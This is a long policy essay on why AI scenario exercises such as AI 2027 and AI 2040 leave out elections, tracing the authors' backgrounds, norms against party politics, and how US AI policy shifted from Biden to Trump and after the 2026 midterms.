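An average can also hide the risk a planner most needs to know about. Suppose the deal has a 95 percent chance of surviving an election if the president's party keeps the White House and a 75 percent chance if it loses, with both results equally likely. The average is still 85 percent. But the deal has a 90 percent chance of surviving two elections if the same party wins both, and only a 56 percent chance if the White House changes hands each time. Designers who expect two changes would put more effort into winning over the opposition before signing.

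The time an exercise covers greatly affects how much harm the omission does, but it doesn't explain the omission well. If authors left elections out because their horizons were very short or very long, exercises covering five to fifteen years would include them. CFG's scenarios run to 2032, the Council on Foreign Relations asked about 2035 and *AI 2040* covers fourteen years, yet none varies an election.

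### If nobody can predict politics

An author might reply that nobody can say anything useful about the election of 2036. The best evidence for this comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock adds that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance about five years out.

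In 2023, however, Tetlock and several colleagues published results for forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat other forecasters on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. Some political developments therefore remain partly predictable for a long time, though nothing in these results suggests that election winners are among them.

Tetlock's evidence is a good reason not to write a story that depends on one candidate winning in 2036, but it does little to justify leaving the election out of a set of scenarios. Planners developed scenarios for the uncertainties they couldn't forecast. Writers on AI already accept this about technology. Experts disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive, so Sullivan and Feldman plan for worlds with and without it.

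An author could test Plan A by writing two versions, one in which the president who takes office in January 2033 supports the deal and one in which that president wants to leave it. The author wouldn't have to name either president, guess their party, or invent the parties' future beliefs.

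## Who writes the exercises, and why they avoid party politics

There are two possible explanations for why nobody has published those two versions of Plan A, though neither fits the authors as well as one might expect. People who write about advanced AI may have trained in computer science and seldom think about elections. Or they may think about elections but see themselves as neutral experts who should stay out of party politics.

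### What the authors did before

The table gives the backgrounds of people connected with five exercises. Most of the details for *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* come from the AI Futures Project's team page, the biographies in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025).

| Exercise | Person | Background |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* | Daniel Kokotajlo | Began a doctorate in philosophy; governance research at OpenAI |
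| *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* | Thomas Larsen | Safety research at MIRI; founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group |
| *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* | Eli Lifland | Forecasting; research on how AI systems fail under attack |
| *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* | Romeo Dean | Computer science at Harvard; AI policy fellowship |
| *AI 2027* | Scott Alexander | Psychiatrist and blogger |
| *AI 2040* | Brendan Halstead | Mathematics at MIT; AI policy fellowship |
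| *AI 2040* | Ryan Greenblatt | AI safety research at Redwood Research |
| Sullivan and Feldman's matrix | Jake Sullivan | Degrees in international relations and law; presidential campaigns; national security adviser, 2021–2025 |
| Sullivan and Feldman's matrix | Tal Feldman | Law student; built AI systems for the US government |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation | Duncan Cass-Beggs, who leads its work on global AI risks | Headed strategic foresight at the OECD |
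| *Intelligence Rising* | Shahar Avin | Doctorate in the philosophy of science |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Ross Gruetzemacher | Professor of business analytics |

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* have seven authors between them, who fit the stereotype fairly well. Their biographies mention computer science, mathematics and philosophy, but no degree in politics. The only policy degree on the AI Futures Project's team page belongs to its chief of staff, Nicole Sanna, who isn't an author of either scenario. But four of the seven have policy experience. Larsen founded a group that lobbied Congress, Dean and Halstead held policy fellowships, and Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI.

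It is harder to say whether people who work on AI safety generally have a technical training. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together several surveys, but reports nobody's field of study:

- AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers from June to August 2022, so the sample was technical by design.
- AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021. On the question of what would help them, the analysis compares 89 people in industry with 31 academics. One of the organisers guessed that half of all the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.
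- A survey about an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, had 61 respondents, most of whom planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next.

The analysis divides people by career stage, whether they work in industry or academia, and the continent where they took their first degree. These categories don't show how many studied politics. The surveys also predate the rapid growth of AI policy work after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

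A more recent estimate, from the Center for AI Policy in 2025, covers jobs rather than training. It put the American AI governance workforce at about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. So even among people who work on governance, most don't work with politicians day to day. The center was an advocacy group looking for funds, so it had an interest in the result.

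### Authors who know politics leave elections out too

If training explains the omission, authors who have studied politics or worked in it should include elections more often than authors who haven't. Sullivan is the clearest counterexample. He advised Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016 and later served a president whose party lost the White House in 2024. He also helped write a 2020 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on whether American foreign policy serves the middle class. Researchers interviewed people in Ohio, Colorado and Nebraska for the study. Sullivan is very unlikely to have overlooked voters, but the matrix he published with Feldman has no axis for who governs in Washington.

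Barry Pavel, the first-named author of RAND's report on the rise and fall of nations, worked on the National Security Council staff under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. He saw a change of government from inside the White House, but his report's scenarios hold domestic politics fixed.

*AI 2027* has the longest account of an election in any of these exercises, and its five authors have much less political experience than Sullivan or Pavel. The prediction therefore fails for both the more and the less politically experienced writers, at least in this small sample.

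The format of the exercises probably explains some of this. A year-by-year story that continues past November 2028 has to mention the election or leave an obvious gap, whereas a matrix has no timeline. A fairer test of whether the writers' backgrounds matter would compare matrices by political scientists with matrices by engineers. Sullivan's and Pavel's matrices at least show that people with political experience don't always use an election as an axis.

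Larsen's case supports the explanation a little more. His work in Washington before he led the writing of *AI 2040* may have helped him see that AI would become a campaign issue, but the team didn't write a version in which a later president abandons the plan.

CFG's team included people with EU foresight experience, and it consulted outside experts on advanced AI. Its planners listed the 2024 American election as a candidate parameter, as a standard planning checklist would have prompted them to do, then dropped it as too far upstream. Training in scenario methods may therefore lead planners to consider an election without making them more likely to include it in the final selection.

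### Training that turns countries into single actors

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who founded a centre for AI governance at Oxford and later joined Google DeepMind. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divides the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. The part on AI politics covers domestic and mass politics as well as international economics and security. Dafoe asks whether surveillance and robotics will make totalitarian governments more durable, how countries will respond to large increases in inequality and unemployment, and whether those responses will help or hinder efforts to govern AI globally.

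The agenda suggests that political training affects what people notice. But it is a list of research questions, and domestic politics is much easier to include in a list than in a matrix with three axes. Many of its questions are also about how AI will affect politics, such as whether it will strengthen dictators, while a scenario planner who varies elections needs to know what a new government would do to AI.

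In a narrower version of the training explanation, the relevant training is in international relations, which often teaches people to treat states as units. Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959) sorts explanations of war into those based on human nature, on the internal organisation of states, and on the system in which states compete. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) builds a theory on the system alone. The theory leaves out whether a state is a democracy and who leads it, because Waltz wanted to explain patterns that recur under every kind of government, such as the tendency of states to balance against a strong rival.

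This would explain why Sullivan, who has a master's degree in international relations, wrote a matrix with a detailed view of China but no view of the next administration. It would also explain why these authors might not feel they had left politics out.

Waltz insisted that his theory couldn't predict the foreign policy of a particular country in a particular year. An exercise about what Washington will do about AI in 2031 requires that kind of prediction. International relations also has a long tradition of studying politics within states, including the work of Allison and Putnam.

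Dafoe's work belongs to both traditions. His theory of military and economic competition is about states that adapt or decline. But in *Honor and War* (2016), he and Devin Caughey compared the international disputes of American presidents raised in the South with those of other presidents. They argue that the South's culture of honour makes people more concerned with their reputation for resolve. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. Dafoe therefore knows that who is president can affect a conflict between states.

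People don't need a degree in international relations to treat a country as one player. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, came from mathematics and philosophy, and the teams in their race model also have no internal politics. Most people already talk about "China" and "Washington" this way, so a course in international relations might only make the habit seem more respectable.

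### From "Politics is the Mind-Killer" to both sides of the aisle

The other explanation is that people who work on AI safety prefer to avoid party politics. An early statement of this attitude is "Politics is the Mind-Killer", a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He argues that people reason badly about politics because they treat arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, they support all of its arguments, and criticising a weak one feels like treason.

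Yudkowsky's main example is a standard puzzle from AI research on machine reasoning, which went roughly like this: Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? Yudkowsky asks why anyone would choose an example that distracts readers and annoys the Republicans among them. He recommends that people making a point about rationality avoid examples from current politics. If the point is about politics, they can use Louis XVI and the French Revolution.

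Yudkowsky's essay is milder than its title suggests. He says he doesn't want the blog to be apolitical, and he allows political subjects where they are relevant. He objects to gratuitous digs at a party. How a government will respond to superintelligence is a political subject, so his essay gives no reason to leave elections out of a scenario, though it gives a good one for not naming the parties. Leaving the president in *AI 2027* unnamed serves much the same purpose as using Louis XVI as an example, since readers can think about the president's decisions without first considering whether they voted for him.

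The post became one of the best-known essays on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, and readers often cite its title as a rule against discussing politics at all. The forum's moderators still keep most posts about current politics off the front page. Alexander wrote for LessWrong before he started his own blog, Kokotajlo published his 2021 forecast there, and staff of the organisation that runs the site spent months working on *AI 2040*, so both writing teams knew the norm.

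But at least one of them doesn't follow it personally. In October 2024, Alexander endorsed Kamala Harris and two minor candidates as alternatives to Donald Trump. According to his post introducing *AI 2027*, he began volunteering on the scenario that month. But the scenario leaves out the party of every American politician.

When AI safety groups began to lobby governments, the preference for neutrality became a strategy of courting both parties. Alexander describes the Center for AI Policy, which Larsen founded, as advising policymakers "on both sides of the aisle". Even Public First, which exists to influence elections, backs candidates from both parties who support AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched it in 2025.

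There is some evidence that avoiding party politics works. According to one count, 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Talking about a risk is much easier than voting for a costly law, but advocates who had attached themselves to one party would probably have had more trouble reaching the other.

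The apolitical self-image and training share a weakness as explanations for the missing elections. If the self-image were the cause, the exercises closest to LessWrong would avoid elections most, but *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are the ones that describe a presidential campaign. The British Government Office for Science and the Council on Foreign Relations have much weaker ties to that community, and neither varies an election. The norm can explain why the Vice President in *AI 2027* has no party, but not why the scenario gives his campaign only one result.

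### Leicht's case against neutral expertise

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the neutral approach has stopped working. He argued this after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President Vance rejected safety as the main theme.

In 2023 most politicians knew little about AI and admitted it, so an expert could explain the technology and recommend caution in the same conversation. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates several times and later founded an AI safety institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit. Advocates could also adapt their argument to the listener, emphasizing national security with conservatives and the need to restrain big technology companies with liberals.

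Leicht thinks this fails now because politicians believe they already understand AI and are less willing to let an outsider brief them. The experts have also acquired reputations, and anyone can look up which side they took on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A Republican who hears a clever new case for regulation may simply notice that the Biden administration wanted the same thing.

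He then considers the other ways a cause can get politicians to act. Safety regulation does well in polls, but hardly any voters call it a priority. Neither party has made it part of its platform, so a Democratic victory wouldn't help it, yet it is linked to the Democrats closely enough for Republicans to attack it. It is also a poor fit for what commentators call Secret Congress, the quiet passage of bipartisan bills on subjects that get little attention. That works for cheap policies, but slowing down AI could be expensive and look like a concession to China.

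Leicht argues that relabelling proposals as "AI security" won't help unless the proposals themselves change. He imagines Congress quickly recognising Paulus, the head of AI security, as Saulus, the former head of AI safety. He also warns advocates against small victories that tie them to unpopular laws.

A reader of Leicht's essay compares this to the debate over nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s. Scientists who wanted a test ban relied on their expertise. That became a weakness when equally qualified scientists, such as the physicist Edward Teller, argued the opposite, and the public stopped seeing any of them as objective.

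Leicht's argument has an implication for scenario exercises, although he doesn't write about them. If readers already associate the author with a party, as people in Washington do with Sullivan because they know which president he served, leaving parties out of the text does less to earn their trust than it used to. An exercise without elections then still can't test a plan against a change of government, and the omission does little to make it seem neutral.

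Leicht, on the other hand, wants advocates to save their political capital for the most important fights, and would presumably advise against using it on a story in which the Republicans cause a disaster. His observation that no notable Democrat had campaigned on a record of regulating AI is now out of date. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, has since made it a large part of his campaign for Congress, and a political committee funded by AI investors has spent money against him. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* supports Leicht's broader point, describing a technical community that raised the alarm before building a coalition with wide appeal.

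### Learned helplessness

In a widely discussed 2026 post, the head of a European think tank that briefs officials on AI risk argued that the main obstacle to safer AI is a lack of political will rather than research. He attributed much of the neglect of political work to an aversion to politics and to "learned helplessness", meaning that people have stopped trying because they assume nothing will work. Researchers gain status among their colleagues from new ideas, whereas advocates have to repeat the same message to many officials and can rarely prove that it changed anything.

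He also described how people in the field censor themselves. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. His own think tank hesitated for two weeks before refusing to sign. It had also once removed the page about risks from its website, which he now thinks was a mistake.

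The post drew several objections. One reader doubted that existing safety measures would be enough even if governments imposed them all, but agreed that many researchers should move into advocacy. Greenblatt, whose estimates the post had used, replied that political will would reduce the danger by less than he once thought. He now estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 19 percent under an agreement like Plan A, up from his earlier 7 percent, compared with about 45 percent at roughly today's level of effort.

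The think tank's head made the same criticism of *AI 2040*, saying that its framework treats political will as fixed when advocates could try to increase it. He wants advocates to persuade the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs matter most. Although he has overcome the aversion to politics, he gives little attention to how many of those people the next election will replace, except to say that officials neglect problems they expect to arrive after they leave office.

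### Charities, civil servants and readers

Some authors have legal reasons to avoid party politics, so its absence is not necessarily an oversight. The AI Futures Project is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the main kind of American charity. Federal law bars such charities from intervening in a campaign for or against any candidate for public office. The Internal Revenue Service explained in 2007 that a charity can break this rule without naming a candidate, by identifying one through their party or the distinctive features of their platform. The risk is greatest when a text refers to voting in a particular upcoming election.

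So a charity's lawyers would have good reason to worry if it published a story in October 2028 in which one party's victory leads to human extinction. The rule is much less of an obstacle to a story about unnamed presidents in 2033. It also allows charities to discuss officials who aren't candidates. MIRI is a charity too, and the Harms essay it published discusses Donald Trump by name.

Civil servants have a similar duty. The British Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the government of the day impartially, and to act so that a future government could trust them equally. This explains why the Government Office for Science wouldn't publish a scenario in which a named party wins and ruins the economy. But before a general election, British departments prepare for a possible change of government by drafting separate briefings for the parties that might take power. They keep those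 drafts private, so impartiality limits what officials publish much more than what they plan for.

Authors also worry about losing readers. Vice President Vance might have been less likely to read *AI 2027* if it had blamed his party for the end of the world. The scenario names no party, but one critic thought the Vice President's campaign was so long and so irrelevant to the plot that it needed a special explanation. The critic was struck to learn that Vance had read the scenario. Vance spoke about reading it after publication, so this is weak evidence of a motive. Another commenter explained the campaign more simply, by pointing out that 2028 is an election year.

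The authors edit with their audience in mind. Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he isn't listed as an author of *AI 2040* partly so that he can discuss it freely with "less PR blowback". Someone warned him not to use the term "UBI" (universal basic income), and the scenario calls its payments a citizen's dividend. The team also moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it thought they would put off policymakers in Washington. A team this careful about wording would probably hesitate to write "Republican" or "Democrat".

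None of these reasons prevents an author from including two election results without naming the winners. Readers may guess each winner's party, but their guesses might differ, because politicians' positions on AI often crossed party lines in the summer of 2026.

### Not seeing politics, or not publishing it

A published scenario may leave out elections for several reasons. Its authors may never have thought about them, may have judged them unimportant, may have felt unqualified to write about them, or may have considered them important but kept them out of the text. Evidence from outside the published text can help distinguish these explanations.

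Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that *AI 2040* deliberately leaves it ambiguous who wins in 2028. He added that whoever wins will carry out the policy they argued for in the campaign. This brings the scenario closer to varying the election than its text suggests. If the candidates campaign on different plans and the winner keeps the promise, a reader could treat the five plans as five possible election results, although the elections of 2032 and 2036 would still be missing.

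Kokotajlo also described safeguards against a bad government. If regulators punished companies they disliked, outsiders could notice, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research. He wants several countries to have advanced AI because a government could otherwise nationalise its companies and leave "one man" in control of everything. He also worries that Congress and the Supreme Court couldn't restrain a president if they didn't know how the government's AIs were trained. So the authors designed the plan with an abusive president in mind, even though they assumed a wise one in the story.

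Private games are even better evidence, because they aren't written for readers who might take offense. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group's games usually include a power struggle between the president and the AI companies. In one game that began with an agreement like Plan A, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. In others, as described earlier, a new administration ended the slowdown. The AI Futures Project has clearly seen that domestic politics can disrupt its plans. It may have left this out of the scenario to keep the recommendation simple, or because, as it admits, it lacks expertise in American politics.

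A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* suggested listing the political assumptions behind the scenario. The list wouldn't need to name a party and would pose little legal risk. The authors could publish it quickly if they were only holding back what they already knew, but difficulty writing it would suggest they hadn't worked the assumptions out.

*Intelligence Rising* sessions are mostly private, so its designers have little reason to fear tax officials or partisan readers. Yet in the session that TIME described, one team played the whole United States. The designers may have overlooked domestic politics or removed it to keep the game playable, but fear of publicity is an unlikely reason. An optional election round in the written rules would show that they had considered elections rather than overlooked them, as would notes from a trial session in which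 they tested an election and dropped it.

CFG's planners have publicly explained why they dropped the 2024 election. They were willing to name Trump in the text, so dropping the election was a judgement about method. RAND's interviewers didn't ask about elections, but their notes could show whether any of the experts raised the subject anyway.

Drafts would be the most direct evidence that authors deliberately left politics out. A deleted chapter in which the other candidate wins, or a reviewer's request to remove a party's name, would be hard to explain otherwise. Alexander's examples show that the *AI 2040* team made similar cuts on other subjects, but none involves a party or an election.

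Researchers could also ask each author privately how likely Plan A is to last until 2037 if the president's party wins in 2032, and how likely if it loses. An author who gives the same probability for both thinks the election doesn't matter, and should be able to explain why. If the two probabilities are very different, that would mean the author thinks the election matters and left it out of the published scenario for some other reason.

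## Whether a change of government changes what the exercises measure

Anyone who gives Plan A the same chance of lasting until 2037 whoever wins in 2032 assumes that different administrations treat AI in much the same way. Donald Trump's succession of Joe Biden in January 2025 is a test of this assumption, because the federal government already had an AI policy that Trump could keep or discard. If the technology and the rivalry with China leave presidents little choice, the policy should have changed little.

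Most scenario exercises measure how fast AI improves, how far behind China is and how well people control the systems they build, so a new government is relevant only if it affects one of these.

### What Trump reversed

Biden's main AI policy was Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of advanced systems share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he told his advisers to find anything officials had done under it that might obstruct his own policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). His replacement order, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for AI "free from ideological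 bias or engineered social agendas" and contains no similar reporting requirement.

In June 2025 the government turned the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI also gained a task that had little to do with safety. It is supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology (Kraus, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, 2025).

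Trump's officials also withdrew a rule on chip exports, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which Biden's Commerce Department had issued a week before he left office. Under the rule, 18 close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and others under arms embargoes could not buy them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It later allowed G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

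Policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once. Biden tightened it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 Trump's government began requiring a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped its sale. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip that Biden's rules had kept out of China, if the government received 25 percent. The Commerce Department changed its rules to match in January 2026.

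Permission to sell the H20 didn't guarantee sales, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. But the supply of good chips affects how quickly China can catch up, which is one of the three questions in Sullivan and Feldman's matrix. A president changed the rules on chip sales three times in nine months, and each change could affect the answer to that question.

### What survived

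Some of Biden's policy continued under new names. According to a presentation by NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that housed the old institute, CAISI stays within the agency and serves as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. MacKenzie, responding for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission. A developer that had built a working relationship with the institute didn't have to start again, though CAISI may not test models as often or as critically as the institute would have.

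Export controls also remained in use. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance* recounts that Trump's first administration restricted sales to two Chinese companies, Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and that Biden greatly expanded the controls. Trump's second administration changed which chips China could buy and on what terms, but kept the licensing system.

Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to lead in AI. In October 2024 Biden told national security agencies that the country must lead the world in developing safe AI. Trump's January 2025 order aimed "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Both also tried to speed up data centre construction on federal land. Trump revoked Biden's order on this in July 2025 and issued his own.

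CFG's planners, who dropped the 2024 election from their parameters, had expected it to matter mainly through export controls, open-weight models and the race with China. Export rules changed a great deal, but policy on open-weight models hardly did. In July 2024, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting them, and a year later Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged them. Someone who knew only that the White House had changed parties would have had trouble guessing which of these policies would change.

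### A forecast from July 2024

Valerie Wirtschafter and Derek Belle wrote the Brookings article more than three months before the election. They wrote that the two administrations differed in style but had "some surprising overlap in objectives and policies". Their more specific expectations for a second Trump presidency are a useful test of how much a scenario author could have known in advance.

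| What Brookings expected | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump would repeal Executive Order 14110 and so end its reporting system for developers | He revoked it on his first day |
| Export controls on chips would probably continue or tighten | The controls continued, but Trump let China buy stronger chips |
| The government would pay less attention to civil rights | The AI Action Plan recommended dropping diversity, misinformation and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk |
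| It would keep its attention on extreme harms, such as those from biotechnology | The plan covered some risks, but Trump later called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax |
| Voluntary commitments might appeal to Trump more than binding rules | CAISI offers companies testing and joint research |

Other forecasts from the time were similar. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the vote, predicted that either candidate would pursue American dominance in technology, though by different means, and that security concerns, the technology industry and competition with China would heavily influence the winner's approach. Fortune (2024) quoted Aaron Cooper, of a software trade group, who saw "a lot of similarity" between the Trump and Biden approaches.

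Brookings predicted domestic policy well, partly because Trump had announced much of it. He had promised to rescind Biden's order, and the Republican platform included the same promise. Wirtschafter and Belle also explained that the order was easy to undo because Congress had failed to pass a comprehensive AI law. The White House had therefore relied on executive powers, which left its policy "particularly vulnerable" to a change of president. An author in 2024 could have used this information to write two believable versions of 2025.

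The forecast was least accurate on chip exports to China. This counts against the argument that rivalry makes presidents behave alike, because rivalry should influence chip exports more than any other policy. Two presidents who both wanted to beat China could still choose opposite policies, since one might decide that selling it chips was worth the revenue or would keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

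Comparing policy before and after an election doesn't show how much the election caused, since nobody knows what Kamala Harris would have done. The case that the election mattered is strongest for the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which Brookings expected her to keep as a guide. It is weaker for the general loss of interest in AI safety. Kraus considers the change of administration a major cause but finds others, including lobbying, growing evidence that AI was profitable, and fear of Chinese competition after DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. Harris would have faced some of the same pressure. Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI law in 2024, came to support a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

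### Changes of course without an election

France turned against regulating general-purpose AI models without a change of president. Kraus describes how France, under Emmanuel Macron, proposed extending the EU's AI Act to these models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules about 18 months later, in late 2023. In between, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former minister in Macron's government, had warned that the Act could kill the company.

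Trump's statements about AI changed even faster in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

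These remarks are weaker evidence of a change in policy than the decisions about chips. A task force can study a danger without restricting any company, and a president can accept "guardrails" while rejecting "robust regulation" if he means something mild by "guardrails". Still, a scenario that based Trump's part on his September remarks would have needed revision three weeks later. The change from "hoax" to task force also came a month before the midterm elections, so the results can't explain it, though worry about them might.

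### Party, leader or public opinion

Which party wins is the obvious choice for an exercise with room for one domestic variable, but its usefulness depends on the policy. It would have worked well for Executive Order 14110, since the parties had taken opposite positions on it, but badly for chip sales, which divided Republicans. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected when the government let Nvidia resume selling the H20. That decision depended on the president and whom he listened to, as Krasner's criticism of Allison would suggest.

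Neither party affiliation nor the president's position explains what happened to data centres in 2026. In August Trump was urging communities to accept them for the jobs and tax revenue, as St. George (2026) reported in *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*, while governors were moving to restrict them. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had imposed the first statewide moratorium in July, pausing new projects that needed more than 50 megawatts of electricity. By then, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict data centres. Maine's Democratic legislature had passed a moratorium, but the state's Democratic governor vetoed it.

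Texas went in a similar direction under a Republican. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* that Governor Greg Abbott at first supported data centres. In June he told regulators to make them pay for the energy infrastructure they used, and in August he paused approvals of new grid connections during an audit. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed this as "nothing more than an election year stunt". In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate, David Crowley, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him for being too soft, and then supported one.

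Public opinion is the best single explanation for these shifts, but elections gave politicians a reason to respond to it. Abbott and Hochul were running for re-election, and Crowley was running for the first time. An exercise that changed policy only after a new governor took office would have missed what they did beforehand. One that varied only the winner's party would also have overstated the differences between the candidates in Texas and Wisconsin.

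### From votes to computing power

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the result largely to the cost of living, the Iran war and Trump's unpopularity, and ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that data centres weren't among most voters' top issues. An election can therefore change AI policy even when most voters care more about other issues. In *AI 2027* the Vice President wins largely because of what happens with AI, so the story leaves out this possibility.

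Data centres were nevertheless prominent in the campaign. Candidates and their supporters spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whom Data Center Watch tracked, 32 supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a *Newsweek* analysis that found the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose. This doesn't show that they lost because of data centres, since many Republicans lost that night for other reasons.

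These votes can affect AI capability more through the states than through Congress, which would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers, to restrict data centres. Governors can influence permits, regulation and tax breaks, though some of this needs their legislatures' approval. In *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure*, Jassem (2026) calculates that the states whose governorships changed to the Democrats hold 37 percent of America's planned data centre capacity. In *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans*, Bickerton (2026) cites a CNN estimate that Texas alone is due to get a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure.

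Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that two days after the vote, the Nasdaq 100 was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion in market value, amid investors' fears that the Democrats' victory would stall construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the American capacity expected to open in 2028. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned expansion.

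It's hard to tell how much of the fall in share prices the election caused, because investors were already worried about higher interest rates and whether spending on AI would pay off. Shares in some smaller AI infrastructure companies had been falling since early October. In Texas, Abbott had stopped new grid approvals before anyone voted, so Hinojosa's victory may change less there than her promises suggest.

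A rough calculation shows how much a pause could delay the timeline in an exercise. Suppose American data centre capacity would have doubled in 2028, from 100 units to 200 (an invented growth rate). If companies lose 30 percent of the additions, they finish the year with 170 units, a level they would otherwise have reached about three months earlier. If they lose 30 percent of each year's additions for four years, they end up about eleven months behind.

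Even a three-month delay would matter in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival by only two months. But delaying data centres doesn't delay AI capability by the same amount, because companies can build in other states or abroad, prioritise research over other uses of their chips, and find ways to do more with less computing power. UBS also described the capacity only as at risk, so companies might not lose it.

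By early December most of the expected changes had not begun, because the new governors and Congress don't take office until January 2027. More cities had moved to ban data centres. *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026) reports that of the 55 local data-centre measures that passed across 13 states, 52 favoured limits. OpenAI announced new commitments to the communities around its sites two days after the election and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Crowley, now governor-elect, talked about disclosing water and energy use, seeking local consent and protecting residents from higher bills, all milder than a ban.

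Such rules could help the industry. Owens cites an expert at an industry conference in Boston who said that making data centres pay their own utility costs and limiting their use of clean water would ease local concerns and benefit projects. Hinojosa's proposed moratorium would last until the Texas legislature passed new protections. The legislature meets in January 2027 for up to 140 days, so the pause could end within months if lawmakers agree. If they don't, it could last much longer, because the next regular session is in 2029. The effect on computing power in 2028 depends heavily on whether they agree in the 2027 session.

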